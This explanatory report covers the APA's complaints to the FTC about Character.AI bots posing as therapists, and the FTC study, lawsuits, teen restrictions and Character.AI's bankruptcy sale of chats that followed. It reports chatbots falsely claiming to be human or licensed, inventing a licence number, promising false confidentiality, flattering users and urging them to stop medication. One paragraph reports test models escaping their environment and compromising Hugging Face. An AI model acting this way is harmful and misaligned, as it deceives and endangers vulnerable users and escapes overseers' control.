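# How regulators and Character.AI responded to the American Psychological Association's warnings about chatbots posing as therapists

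## What did Evans and the APA ask regulators to do?

In December 2024 the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest US association of psychologists, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to investigate chatbots that present themselves as mental health professionals. Arthur C. Evans Jr., the APA's chief executive, wrote the letter and repeated the complaint to an FTC panel in February 2025. His main example both times was Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Over the next two years the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, states and courts took up the issue, and Character.AI restricted minors' use of its app. The order of events does not show that the APA caused any of this, but its complaints give a standard for judging what followed.

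The APA represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates. Evans had already argued in a statement to a Senate forum that psychology should inform how policymakers regulate AI (Evans, 2023).

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI. Google does not own the company, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google had spent nearly $3 billion to rehire the two men and license the technology. Users make most of the characters by giving each one a name, a picture and a personality. Other users then chat with the character, and a language model generates its replies. A person with no training can therefore publish a "psychologist", and nobody has to check. One such character had been in more than 4.9 million chats by September 2025.

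### The letter and the two lawsuits

Evans asked the FTC to investigate deceptive practices on any chatbot platform, though he named only Character.AI. Mashable reviewed the letter and printed its central argument in an article that now appears as Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Evans wrote that chatbots were passing themselves off as human and as "qualified, licensed professionals", and that stopping this "seems to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". He added that Texas authorities could use the law to stop a human who falsely claimed to be such a professional.

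The writer Leah Harris (2025) quoted other complaints from the letter. The chatbots were "not FDA-cleared digital health tools", meaning the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed them. Their makers did not have to provide evidence that the chatbots worked or were safe. They also did not have to comply with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information held by health care providers, insurers and their contractors.

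Evans relied on two lawsuits as evidence. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleges that chatbots drew her son into sexual and romantic role play. According to a New York Times report that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, she also alleges that one chatbot claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Garcia (2025) later told the Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to someone who could help.

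The second case concerns J.F., a 17-year-old in Texas with autism, whose family sued on 9 December 2024. His parents had limited his screen time, and he had become violent towards them. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, Character.AI persuaded him that the limits were serious child abuse and eventually suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. J.F. had also confided in a "psychologist" character, whose picture showed a sympathetic middle-aged woman on a couch. When he described the quarrel with his parents, it replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you", according to a screenshot in the lawsuit.

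These are the families' allegations, and the screenshot is the firmest part of them. Neither case isolates the effect of a chatbot's false claim to be licensed. Setzer's alleged dependence was largely romantic, and *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, a case page from the family's own lawyers at Tech Justice Law, attributes the encouragement of J.F.'s self-harm to multiple chatbots. The allegations are enough to justify asking for an investigation, but they fall well short of proving that therapist characters specifically caused the harm.

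### Why deception?

States normally deal with impostors through licensing law, but licensing protects only particular titles. The APA's chief of psychology, Prinstein (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that most states restrict the title "psychologist" but let anyone use "therapist." A chatbot that calls itself a therapist may therefore break no licensing rule.

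Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or choose. The FTC (2016) restated this test from its 1983 policy. A claim to hold a licence is clearly material to someone deciding whether to follow advice about suicidal thoughts. It is harder to show that the claim is likely to mislead, because Character.AI already displayed notices that its characters were not real people. Evans argued that the technology had changed what a reasonable person would notice. Ten years earlier, he said, it might have been obvious that one was not talking to a person, "but today, it's not so obvious". In *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, Maggie Harrison Dupré described asking a popular therapist character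 whether it was an AI. It replied that it was "a real-life trained therapist".

The FTC had just applied the same theory to a different profession. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. In the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the commissioners charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its documents. The claim was therefore unsubstantiated and violated Section 5. The commission did not have to show that any particular letter or contract had harmed a customer. In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to order DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop advertising the service as equal to a real lawyer without evidence. The commission explained in letters to members of the public, included in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025),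 that the order covers claims about any professional service. It would therefore have applied if DoNotPay had moved into robot therapy.

The parallel with Character.AI is imperfect because DoNotPay wrote its own advertisements. On Character.AI, a user names the character, a model generates the claim to a licence, and the company's notices contradict it, so the company could argue that it never made the claim. Vaile Wright, the APA's senior director of health care innovation, thought this contradiction was the problem. She told Mashable that platforms disclaimed mental health services in their terms while hosting bots that advertised mental health expertise, and that consumers should not have to sort out the difference.

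A second limit matters more for what the APA wanted. Commenters had asked the FTC to make DoNotPay add disclaimers, undergo audits and collect less data. The commission declined all three requests because its case concerned what the company had claimed. A company can satisfy this kind of order by dropping the claim, without testing its product.

### The problem of agreement

In his presentation to the FTC panel in February 2025, Evans used the same two cases and added an argument largely separate from the issue of false titles. He said the bots had encouraged the boys' beliefs instead of challenging them, even when the beliefs became dangerous. He called the algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do" and said a human therapist who gave such answers could lose a licence or face civil or criminal liability.

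This tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when they are wrong or in danger is called sycophancy. Older therapy chatbots such as Woebot followed rules and scripts written by mental health professionals. Generative chatbots produce unpredictable replies, and their developers commonly train them to be agreeable, which helps keep people on the platform. A clinician supports a patient but also questions them. Someone who believes that his parents are persecuting him may need help to examine that belief, but a sycophantic bot strengthens it.

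Correct labelling would not solve this problem, because a character labelled as software in every message can still agree that a curfew is abuse. The problem is probably the most important one Evans raised with the FTC, and the one deception law handles worst, because advice can be harmful without any false statement about the adviser. Researchers mentioned in the New York Times report found screenshots in a Reddit community of chatbots encouraging suicide, eating disorders and violence, but people post the conversations that shock them, so the screenshots cannot show how often this happens.

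Put together, the letter and the presentation contain five concerns:

1. **False claims to be human or to hold a licence.** Evans made both complaints in the letter.
2. **Replies that reinforce dangerous beliefs.** He argued this before the FTC panel, and J.F.'s case illustrates it.
3. **Harm to minors.** Both cases involve teenagers, and Evans wrote in the letter of danger to "many already vulnerable individuals".
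4. **No proof of safety or benefit.** In the letter he objected that the makers owed nobody any such evidence.
5. **No health privacy protection.** This is the letter's point about HIPAA.

### How the requests grew

Evans formally asked only for an investigation, which could compel companies to hand over internal data or lead to enforcement. Wright was already asking for more in January 2025, when she told Mashable that platforms should stop using protected titles such as "psychologist" and should robustly verify users' ages.

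On 3 September 2025, the month the FTC opened its inquiry, Wright testified for the APA to a House health subcommittee that the association had also urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate. That agency deals with dangerous products, so the request suggests that the APA had come to see the chatbots as hazardous in themselves, whether or not they posed as therapists. Wright asked Congress to ban AI from posing as licensed professionals and to require constant disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. She also asked for independent checks of health claims, clear accountability for harmful advice, and a federal privacy law. She described prescription "digital therapeutics", software that the FDA regulates as medical devices, as a responsible path for newer tools.

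In her summary, Wright attributed both the millions of chats and an apparent endorsement of violence against parents to a single "psychologist" bot, but in her full text she attributed the violent reply only to "a Character.ai chatbot". It is therefore unclear whether the worst quotation in the APA's case came from a bot posing as a professional.

Two months later, the American Psychological Association published its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which a panel of outside experts helped to prepare. It describes how companies escape medical regulation because they offer chatbots for entertainment or general use, or sell apps for "wellness", even though the public uses them for mental health care. The panel therefore asked for evidence standards that depend on how people use a product, and for a new or joint agency approach to fill the gaps in FDA oversight.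 It also asked for independent audits before release of any model that its makers intend for wellness or mental health support, and for independent testing of systems that children can access.

The advisory is more practical about sycophancy than anything Evans had put to the FTC. It says developers should limit sycophancy, prompt users to take breaks, restrict the chatbot's memory so that it does not simulate a continuing relationship, and connect people in crisis with human help. It also calls for the most protective privacy settings by default and a ban on selling health or personal data from conversations with AI systems. Most of these requests went to Congress and to developers, and the FTC could not have granted many of them under its existing powers.

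### The shortage of therapists

One objection to regulation is that many people who talk to a chatbot have no therapist to talk to instead. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah, made this argument in the New York Times report on Evans's presentation. He said he could help at most 40 people a week in one-hour sessions, and that it would be a mistake to let regulation hold back a technology that might reach many more.

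In a study published in *PLOS Mental Health* in February 2025, Hatch and his colleagues asked human clinicians and ChatGPT to respond to short descriptions of fictional couples in therapy, then had 830 people judge which responses were more helpful. ChatGPT's responses scored higher overall, and participants described them as more "empathic", "connecting" and "culturally competent".

The study shows that a chatbot's written advice need not sound crude beside a professional's. But the couples were fictional, nobody received treatment, and the study measured only readers' opinions of the replies. Readers may well prefer the warmer answer, so their ratings are weak evidence against Evans, who complains that chatbots please people when they ought to challenge them. The study also tested ChatGPT on set cases, not a Character.AI persona over months of conversation with a lonely teenager. Hatch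 himself said that chatbots still needed human supervision to conduct therapy.

He and the APA are close on that point. Wright said in January 2025 that the association did not oppose chatbots in general, and she told the House subcommittee that therapeutic chatbots could reach people who might otherwise get no care. The expert panel accepted that studies link some purpose-built apps with lower self-reported stress, depression and loneliness. It found no comparable support for general-purpose chatbots, and too few large, high-quality trials even of the purpose-built ones. It recommended using them alongside a therapist and never as a replacement. That is sound advice for people who have a therapist, but it mostly doesn't answer Hatch's question about people who don't.

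In a 2026 APA survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77 percent said they had patients who used AI, and 35 percent had patients who used it as an additional therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Fifteen percent reported AI-related delusional thinking in patients. These are clinicians' impressions of people already in treatment, so they cannot show how common such harm is among users generally or whether the chatbots caused it. Evans told the magazine that psychologists were willing to build on the technology, but that he saw nothing on the market with the expertise and safety that mental health care requires.

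## What has the FTC done since?

On 11 September 2025, nine months after Evans's letter, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's owner, to explain how they build, test and make money from companion chatbots. One of the questions concerned characters presented as licensed professionals. By early December 2026 the FTC had published no findings from this study and announced no case arising from it. A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which became public in September 2026, mostly concerns other dangers.

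### How a 6(b) study works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission compel companies to answer questions without a specific law enforcement purpose. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the usual process. The commissioners vote to send orders to a small group of companies, often five to ten. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel its order, but the agency can take it to federal court if it doesn't comply. Staff then review the answers and usually write a report, often with recommendations for companies and policymakers. The commission must approve the report before releasing it to the public. The process often takes years.

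In an enforcement investigation, the FTC examines whether particular companies have broken the law. Staff send civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. The FTC may then drop the matter, file a complaint or negotiate a settlement such as DoNotPay's, and in some cases it can seek civil penalties. A 6(b) study doesn't lead directly to any of these outcomes. Commissioner Mark Meador made this point when he voted for the chatbot study, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) that the FTC should act if "appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries" later showed violations.

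Evans had asked for an investigation. The FTC chose the milder tool, though one that still forces companies to hand over internal records.

### What the FTC asked

The FTC announced that it had sent the orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Before the launch, the press had reported that the study would cover the nine largest providers, according to the law firm Hunton's note *FTC to Study AI Chatbot Risks to Children*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the agency had picked the firms "very selectively, because we didn't want this thing to last forever".

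The commission's secretary, Tabor (2025), asked each company in a covering letter to hold a call with FTC staff by 25 September. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave companies 14 days from delivery to say what information they lacked. They had 45 days, until around the end of October 2025, to file full answers, which a company official had to swear to. Most of the questions cover the period since January 2022.

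The order has 23 numbered items. Each company had to state the monthly revenue and profit of each chatbot, break the revenue down by age group, and describe any connection it had drawn between income and the time people spent chatting. It also had to produce its plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. None of the items is specifically about sycophancy, but these records could show whether a company knew that an agreeable chatbot kept people talking. A company that had tested for dangerous agreement would also have to report the results, because the order defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect of a chatbot's replies, design or use.

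The questions on testing covered the period before and after release. Companies had to say what harms they looked for, which safety measures they considered, and why they rejected any of them. They also had to give the job titles and credentials of the people who did this work, and the job title of whoever approved each release. The FTC also wanted documents about concerns that employees had raised. Evans had objected that chatbot makers did not have to show anyone evidence of safety. The order required them to give the FTC whatever evidence they had, but it did not require them to run new tests.

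The FTC asked for the 100 most popular characters in each age group every year, and for the hidden instructions behind the top 25. Companies had to explain how they reviewed and approved new characters, including user-made ones. Questions about minors covered age restrictions, every age assurance method the companies had considered, and how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations. Companies also had to say whether parental controls and similar settings were on by default, and how many people had opted in to each. The FTC also asked what data they collect or infer from conversations, who receives or buys it, and how long they keep it after a user asks for deletion. The order counts health data as personal information, so these questions include health details that users tell chatbots and that HIPAA doesn't protect.

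### Licensed professionals and adult users

The order covers the APA's central complaint. It required companies to describe what they told users about the abilities and limits of characters "presented as licensed professionals", or of characters that claim to give the kind of advice such professionals give. It does not mention therapists or psychologists, so a lawyer character would also count.

The FTC asked for statements that reach users through the chatbots themselves, along with a representative sample of replies, so a company could not answer by sending only its advertisements and terms of service. It also asked how far the company, the user or both determine a character's profile and the limits on its replies. Character.AI's likely defence is that the company itself never claimed a chatbot was licensed, and the answers should show how well that defence fits the way the product works.

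The study also covers adults. Its age groups include 18 to 24 and 25 or over, and its definition of harm has no age limit. But some of the most relevant questions, such as how many complaints reported harm to a user, apply only to minors. In a letter of 9 February 2026, the leaders of the Senate's committee on aging, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), objected that the oldest group was too broad to reveal anything about elderly or disabled people. They described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real person. The senators asked the FTC to examine users like him specifically and to brief their staff by the end of that month.

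Their criticism is fair, because the same column of figures would include both a 30-year-old who relies on a therapist character and an 80-year-old who mistakes a chatbot for a woman in New York.

### Did the APA bring the study about?

Evans's letter for the APA reached the FTC in December 2024, when Lina Khan still chaired it. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025, and Evans spoke to the FTC panel in February. Ferguson later launched the study. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reported that Trump had by then removed the two Democratic commissioners. The remaining three commissioners all voted in favour of the study.

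None of the documents the FTC issued at the launch mentions the APA. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, which authorised the orders, cites as the reason for concern media reports that companies had released companion chatbots without adequately checking the risks to children's safety and privacy. The resolution's examples are obscene role play with minors and instructions for violence, not false professional licences.

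Commissioner Melissa Holyoak has the clearest claim to have started the study. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, recalled that she had already urged the FTC to study children's use of companion chatbots, citing her speeches of 22 April and 4 June 2025. She said she was responding to reports of alarming conversations with young users, such as a Wall Street Journal article on Meta's chatbots and a Washington Post article on teenagers "sexting" with AI. Both articles appeared after her April speech, so neither can have been her original reason. Evans had addressed the FTC panel about two months before that April speech and may have influenced her, but she does not say so in her statement.

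Pressure then grew quickly over the summer. On 14 August Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, warning that they would "be held accountable for their decisions". The next day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Meador opened his statement with the Raine case and then discussed the reports about Meta. He also cited a 2024 New York Times article on a teenager's suicide and Character.AI, which came out before Evans wrote his letter, so the APA and the FTC were partly reacting to the same news.

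A second complaint was closer to the APA's than anything in the commissioners' statements. On 10 June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America, joined by 21 other groups, sent *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state, with a copy to the APA. The groups accused Character.AI and Meta of letting "therapy bots" make false claims about licences and confidentiality.

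As a test, the groups made a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. When they asked about its credentials, the character claimed to hold a North Carolina licence and gave a number that the groups could not find in the state social work board's register. One conversation cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the model can invent a licence against the instructions of the person who created the character. This weakens the argument that users are to blame for such claims.

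The complaint also included a privacy claim based on deception law. Character.AI's most popular therapist character, with 46 million interactions, told the testers that anything they shared was confidential, but the privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations for training and marketing. A false promise of confidentiality can be a deceptive practice even where HIPAA does not apply, so the FTC can act on it without a new privacy law.

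The study would probably have gone ahead without the APA. A commissioner wanted it, and the scandals of August gave her colleagues strong reasons to agree. These reasons don't explain the question about licensed professionals as well, because the press reports the commissioners cited dealt mainly with sex and suicide. That question may have come from Evans's letter, the June complaint, or the FTC's own experience with DoNotPay, but no public document shows which.

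### How the companies responded

Character.AI said it looked forward to "collaborating with the FTC on this inquiry" (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). It pointed to its separate version for under-18s and to disclaimers in every chat. Snap called its chatbot "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations". Meta declined to comment, and Alphabet, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately reply.

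OpenAI and Meta had announced new protections for teenagers earlier that month. OpenAI said parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenager's, switch off features, and be notified when its system detected "acute distress". It would also try to route the most distressing conversations, whatever the user's age, to more capable models. Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teenagers, and would instead direct teenagers to expert resources.

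These announcements came before the orders and within weeks of the Raine lawsuit and the Reuters report, which more likely prompted them. They mostly address conversations that a system can recognise as a crisis. J.F.'s complaints about his parents' screen-time rules might not have looked like a crisis until late on.

### What the study has produced

In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was "already arriving". Full answers had been due the previous autumn, so the original timetable had probably slipped. The order encouraged companies to negotiate narrower requests with FTC staff, which may explain some of the delay. Ferguson expected to publish the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027, and said such studies usually take about five years.

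The FTC's recent studies have varied considerably in length. The agency sent orders about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024 and released the staff report on 17 January 2025 (FTC, 2025). Its study of social media and video streaming companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. At almost 15 months, the chatbot study has already taken longer than the cloud study, but a report in 2027 would still come much sooner than the social media report did. The pace matters less to the APA than the fact that Ferguson wants to study the market before taking enforcement action. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said.

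Ferguson sees the 6(b) study as groundwork for enforcement. He told MLex that the companies' answers would help the FTC understand what consumers expect, and so "judge the falsity" of what companies say about their products. DLA Piper had told its clients that the FTC does not use answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, though they can inform the direction of later cases. Ferguson's remark suggests that they could influence those cases considerably. Evidence of what consumers expect would help most with therapist characters, whose disclaimers make deception harder to prove.

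Ferguson plans to apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising, and to avoid new theories. His record suggests he is cautious about blaming a company for what people make with its tools. He dissented from the FTC's 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews, and the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Character.AI could argue that it, too, shouldn't be blamed for what its users make, although the test in the June complaint would make that harder.

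### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. The confirmation came amid a series of security failures. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker's (2026) *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* reported that the investigation had begun before that disclosure.

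On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands were for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

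Evans had requested this kind of proceeding, but this one is aimed largely at a different problem. Anthropic did not receive an order in the chatbot study, and the FTC has not named Character.AI as a target of the investigation. OpenAI is the only company publicly known to be subject to both the study and the investigation. The marketing and privacy documents demanded in the investigation could reveal misleading claims about emotional support or confidentiality, but neither of Curi's reports mentions companion chatbots or therapist characters.

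The investigation shows that the FTC can move faster when it chooses to. The agency was demanding testimony from executives within months of opening it, while its work on companion chatbots was still a study with a report due in 2027.

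## What did Character.AI change, and did it work?

Character.AI first added warnings, but its therapist characters still claimed to be human or licensed. In late 2025 it went much further and ended open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) for users it identified as under 18. Because this change was voluntary, a new owner could reverse it. That became a practical concern in October 2026, when the company filed for bankruptcy. By early December it had chosen a buyer for the app and most of its users' chats.

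### The warnings

By February 2025 the app had three kinds of warning, according to a company spokesperson quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune. A notice in every chat said that characters were not real people and that users should treat the model's words as fiction. Characters with "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names carried an extra warning not to rely on them for professional advice. When a conversation turned to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up directed the user to a helpline.

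Evans's letter cannot have prompted most of these changes. The general notice existed before Garcia sued in October 2024, and Harrison Dupré reported that the company revised it after her lawsuit. The revised notice and the pop-up both date from that October, about two months before the APA wrote to the FTC. The company was describing the extra warning by January 2025, so it appeared around the same time as the letter. But J.F.'s family had also complained about characters posing as psychologists when they sued on 9 December, and their lawsuit is at least as likely to have prompted the warning.

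The extra warning came closest to addressing the APA's complaint, but it depended on what a user had named the character, so one with a vaguer name could give the same advice without it. After the October lawsuit, Futurism found dozens of characters that advertised expertise in subjects such as "suicide prevention" and "crisis intervention", with no sign that an expert had helped make them.

### Why a disclaimer can fail

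In January 2025, Harrison Dupré tried a "therapist" character that had logged more than a million chats. It told her that it was licensed and had a Harvard degree. When she asked whether it was a real person, it answered, "Haha yes a human," despite a notice at the foot of the chat that it was not.

The notice is always the same, so a regular user has little reason to keep reading it. But the character answers the user's own question when the user has doubts. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for both families, said that when the conversation contradicts the disclaimer, even people who are not vulnerable find it hard "to know who's telling the truth".

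Character.AI replied that its characters are fiction. Its head of communications said that people came to the app to write stories and role-play, and that more than 80 percent of them were adults. For most characters this is a good answer. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips recorded an Oscar Wilde character saying in November 2026, "I am quite human, I assure you", and it is hard to imagine anyone being fooled. A therapist character is different because it does much of what it claims to do. It asks about the user's symptoms, which may be real, and gives advice. The Wilde conversation suggests that, two years after the first lawsuit, the company still had no general rule requiring characters to admit they are software when a user asks.

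### Five long conversations

A year after Futurism's test, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) ran a more thorough one for two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. *No license required* covers five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. One researcher played the same invented user each time, an adult with anxiety and depression who took antidepressants and was unhappy with both the medication and the psychiatrist. The researcher had one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

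The characters were cautious at first. When the user first mentioned stopping the medication, at the 48th message, one character, labeled Therapist 1 in the report, asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to a doctor. Fifteen messages later, it praised the "bravery" of wanting to stop. It was somewhat more cautious at the 68th message, where it recommended tapering under a doctor's guidance. But by about the 97th, it was proposing its own schedule, starting with a 20 percent cut in the dose. When the user said that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

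Psychiatrist 1 took longer to encourage the user to stop the drug. At the 56th message it warned that stopping suddenly could cause withdrawal or a relapse, and at about the 92nd it was still directing the user back to a real psychiatrist. About 57 messages later, it described coming off the drug as "choosing yourself," offered to work out a taper, and said it was proud of the user.

This pattern has a plausible technical cause. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A language model continues the text it is given, so after a hundred sympathetic messages about how bad the medication feels, it is likely to produce more sympathy. Safety training counteracts this tendency, but its influence can weaken as the conversation grows. Sycophancy can get worse over time in the same way. A tester who sends five messages and sees a sensible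 warning would miss these later changes.

Two of the five characters produced taper plans, and one falsely claimed to be licensed. All five promised confidentiality, as did the therapist character in the June 2025 complaint.

The test cannot show how often real users encounter these failures. The tester had only one conversation with each character and kept bringing up stopping the drug, and the groups that ran the test were campaigning for regulation. But the test does show that the failures were easy to produce with some of the app's most popular therapist characters, more than a year after the company revised its main disclaimer. The invented user was an adult, so a restriction on minors would not have prevented them.

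Character.AI could have taken the simpler step of removing many of its therapist characters. Its community guidelines already banned characters that seek to give medical advice, and it could identify therapist characters by name well enough to attach a warning to them. Hengesbach and Winters still found therapist characters easily.

### Ending open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, about seven weeks after the FTC opened its 6(b) study, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. Teenagers could still make videos with characters and use Stories, a feature in which they make choices in a guided plot instead of typing freely.

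The company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. This was an important admission that long, open-ended conversation might itself be the problem, because the disclaimers and pop-ups had treated the danger as one of particular false beliefs or topics. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the steps "extraordinary" and "more conservative than our peers".

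The restriction works only if the company knows which users are under 18. It had relied largely on the birthdates users entered, but then added age assurance. Its own software estimates a user's age from their behavior on the app, and an outside service can check a selfie or an identity document when the estimate is in doubt.

Because such a system judges age by behaviour, it can mistake a teenager for an adult and leave them with full access, including to the therapist characters. It can also mistake an adult for a teenager, and that adult may have to show their face or passport to get back into an app that already holds their intimate conversations. A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and a company that depends on keeping its users has a commercial reason to treat doubtful cases as adults.

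State attorneys general criticized the restriction in a notice to the bankruptcy court, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's blog report *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They said that the restriction applied only to users whom the company accurately identified as minors, that users could circumvent it, and that it did not cover Stories. The first criticism applies to any age limit. The second is an allegation, and Bot Mutiny's account gives no measured failure rate. The third is debatable, since a guided plot gives a teenager far less room to confide in a character than free chat does.

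Even with these gaps, this was the most useful change the company made. Unlike a disclaimer, it would have prevented J.F. and Setzer from having the conversations in the lawsuits, provided the app had correctly identified them as minors.

In 2026 the company announced further measures for users of all ages. Giella reports that they included better access to mental health resources for people who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users.

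### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets the company keep operating under court supervision while it sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the app down if nobody made a workable bid. In court papers, it cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits.

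Available figures suggest that Character.AI was also losing users. The company had reported more than 20 million monthly users, but it had 12 million according to a Justice Department filing in late October. The end of open-ended chat for minors may account for some of the difference. Customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to the same filing.

Disney made the opening bid for part of the business. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. The judge approved the opening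 bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Character.AI valued the winning offer at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs will get the brand, the website, the mobile apps and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Immersive Holdings will get the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

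As of 5 December neither sale was final. The court was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

### The states' conditions

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would expect of any buyer. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports nine conditions in their 28-page notice. Several match what the APA had asked for. The states wanted age checks that do not rely on a self-declared birthdate, limits on open-ended chat for minors, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

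The notice was a warning, not a lawsuit or a formal objection. The states had been negotiating similar terms with Character.AI but had not reached an agreement when the company filed for bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarised the states' view that the existing restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future buyer could reverse them.

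That last concern was reasonable because the company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). After the auction, Character.AI said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. That statement is much weaker than a term in the contract or the court's order, and it does not specifically promise to keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

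### Who gets the chats?

The company's records cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users gave an age under 18. Hong reports that the original sale would have included conversations, IP addresses, location data, and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or share the information.

Whether the company may sell these chats depends partly on what it promised. Federal bankruptcy law gives personal information extra protection if a company has told customers it will not transfer that information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data, but Bot Mutiny read the privacy policy as permitting a transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential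 sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

The office also quoted the chatbot's claims that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without permission. Character.AI had told users to treat such statements as fiction, but a user who believed them may have disclosed far more than they otherwise would, generally without HIPAA's protection.

The office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale of personal data. Lucy L. Thomson took the role on 18 November. She can recommend limits, but the judge decides whether to impose them.

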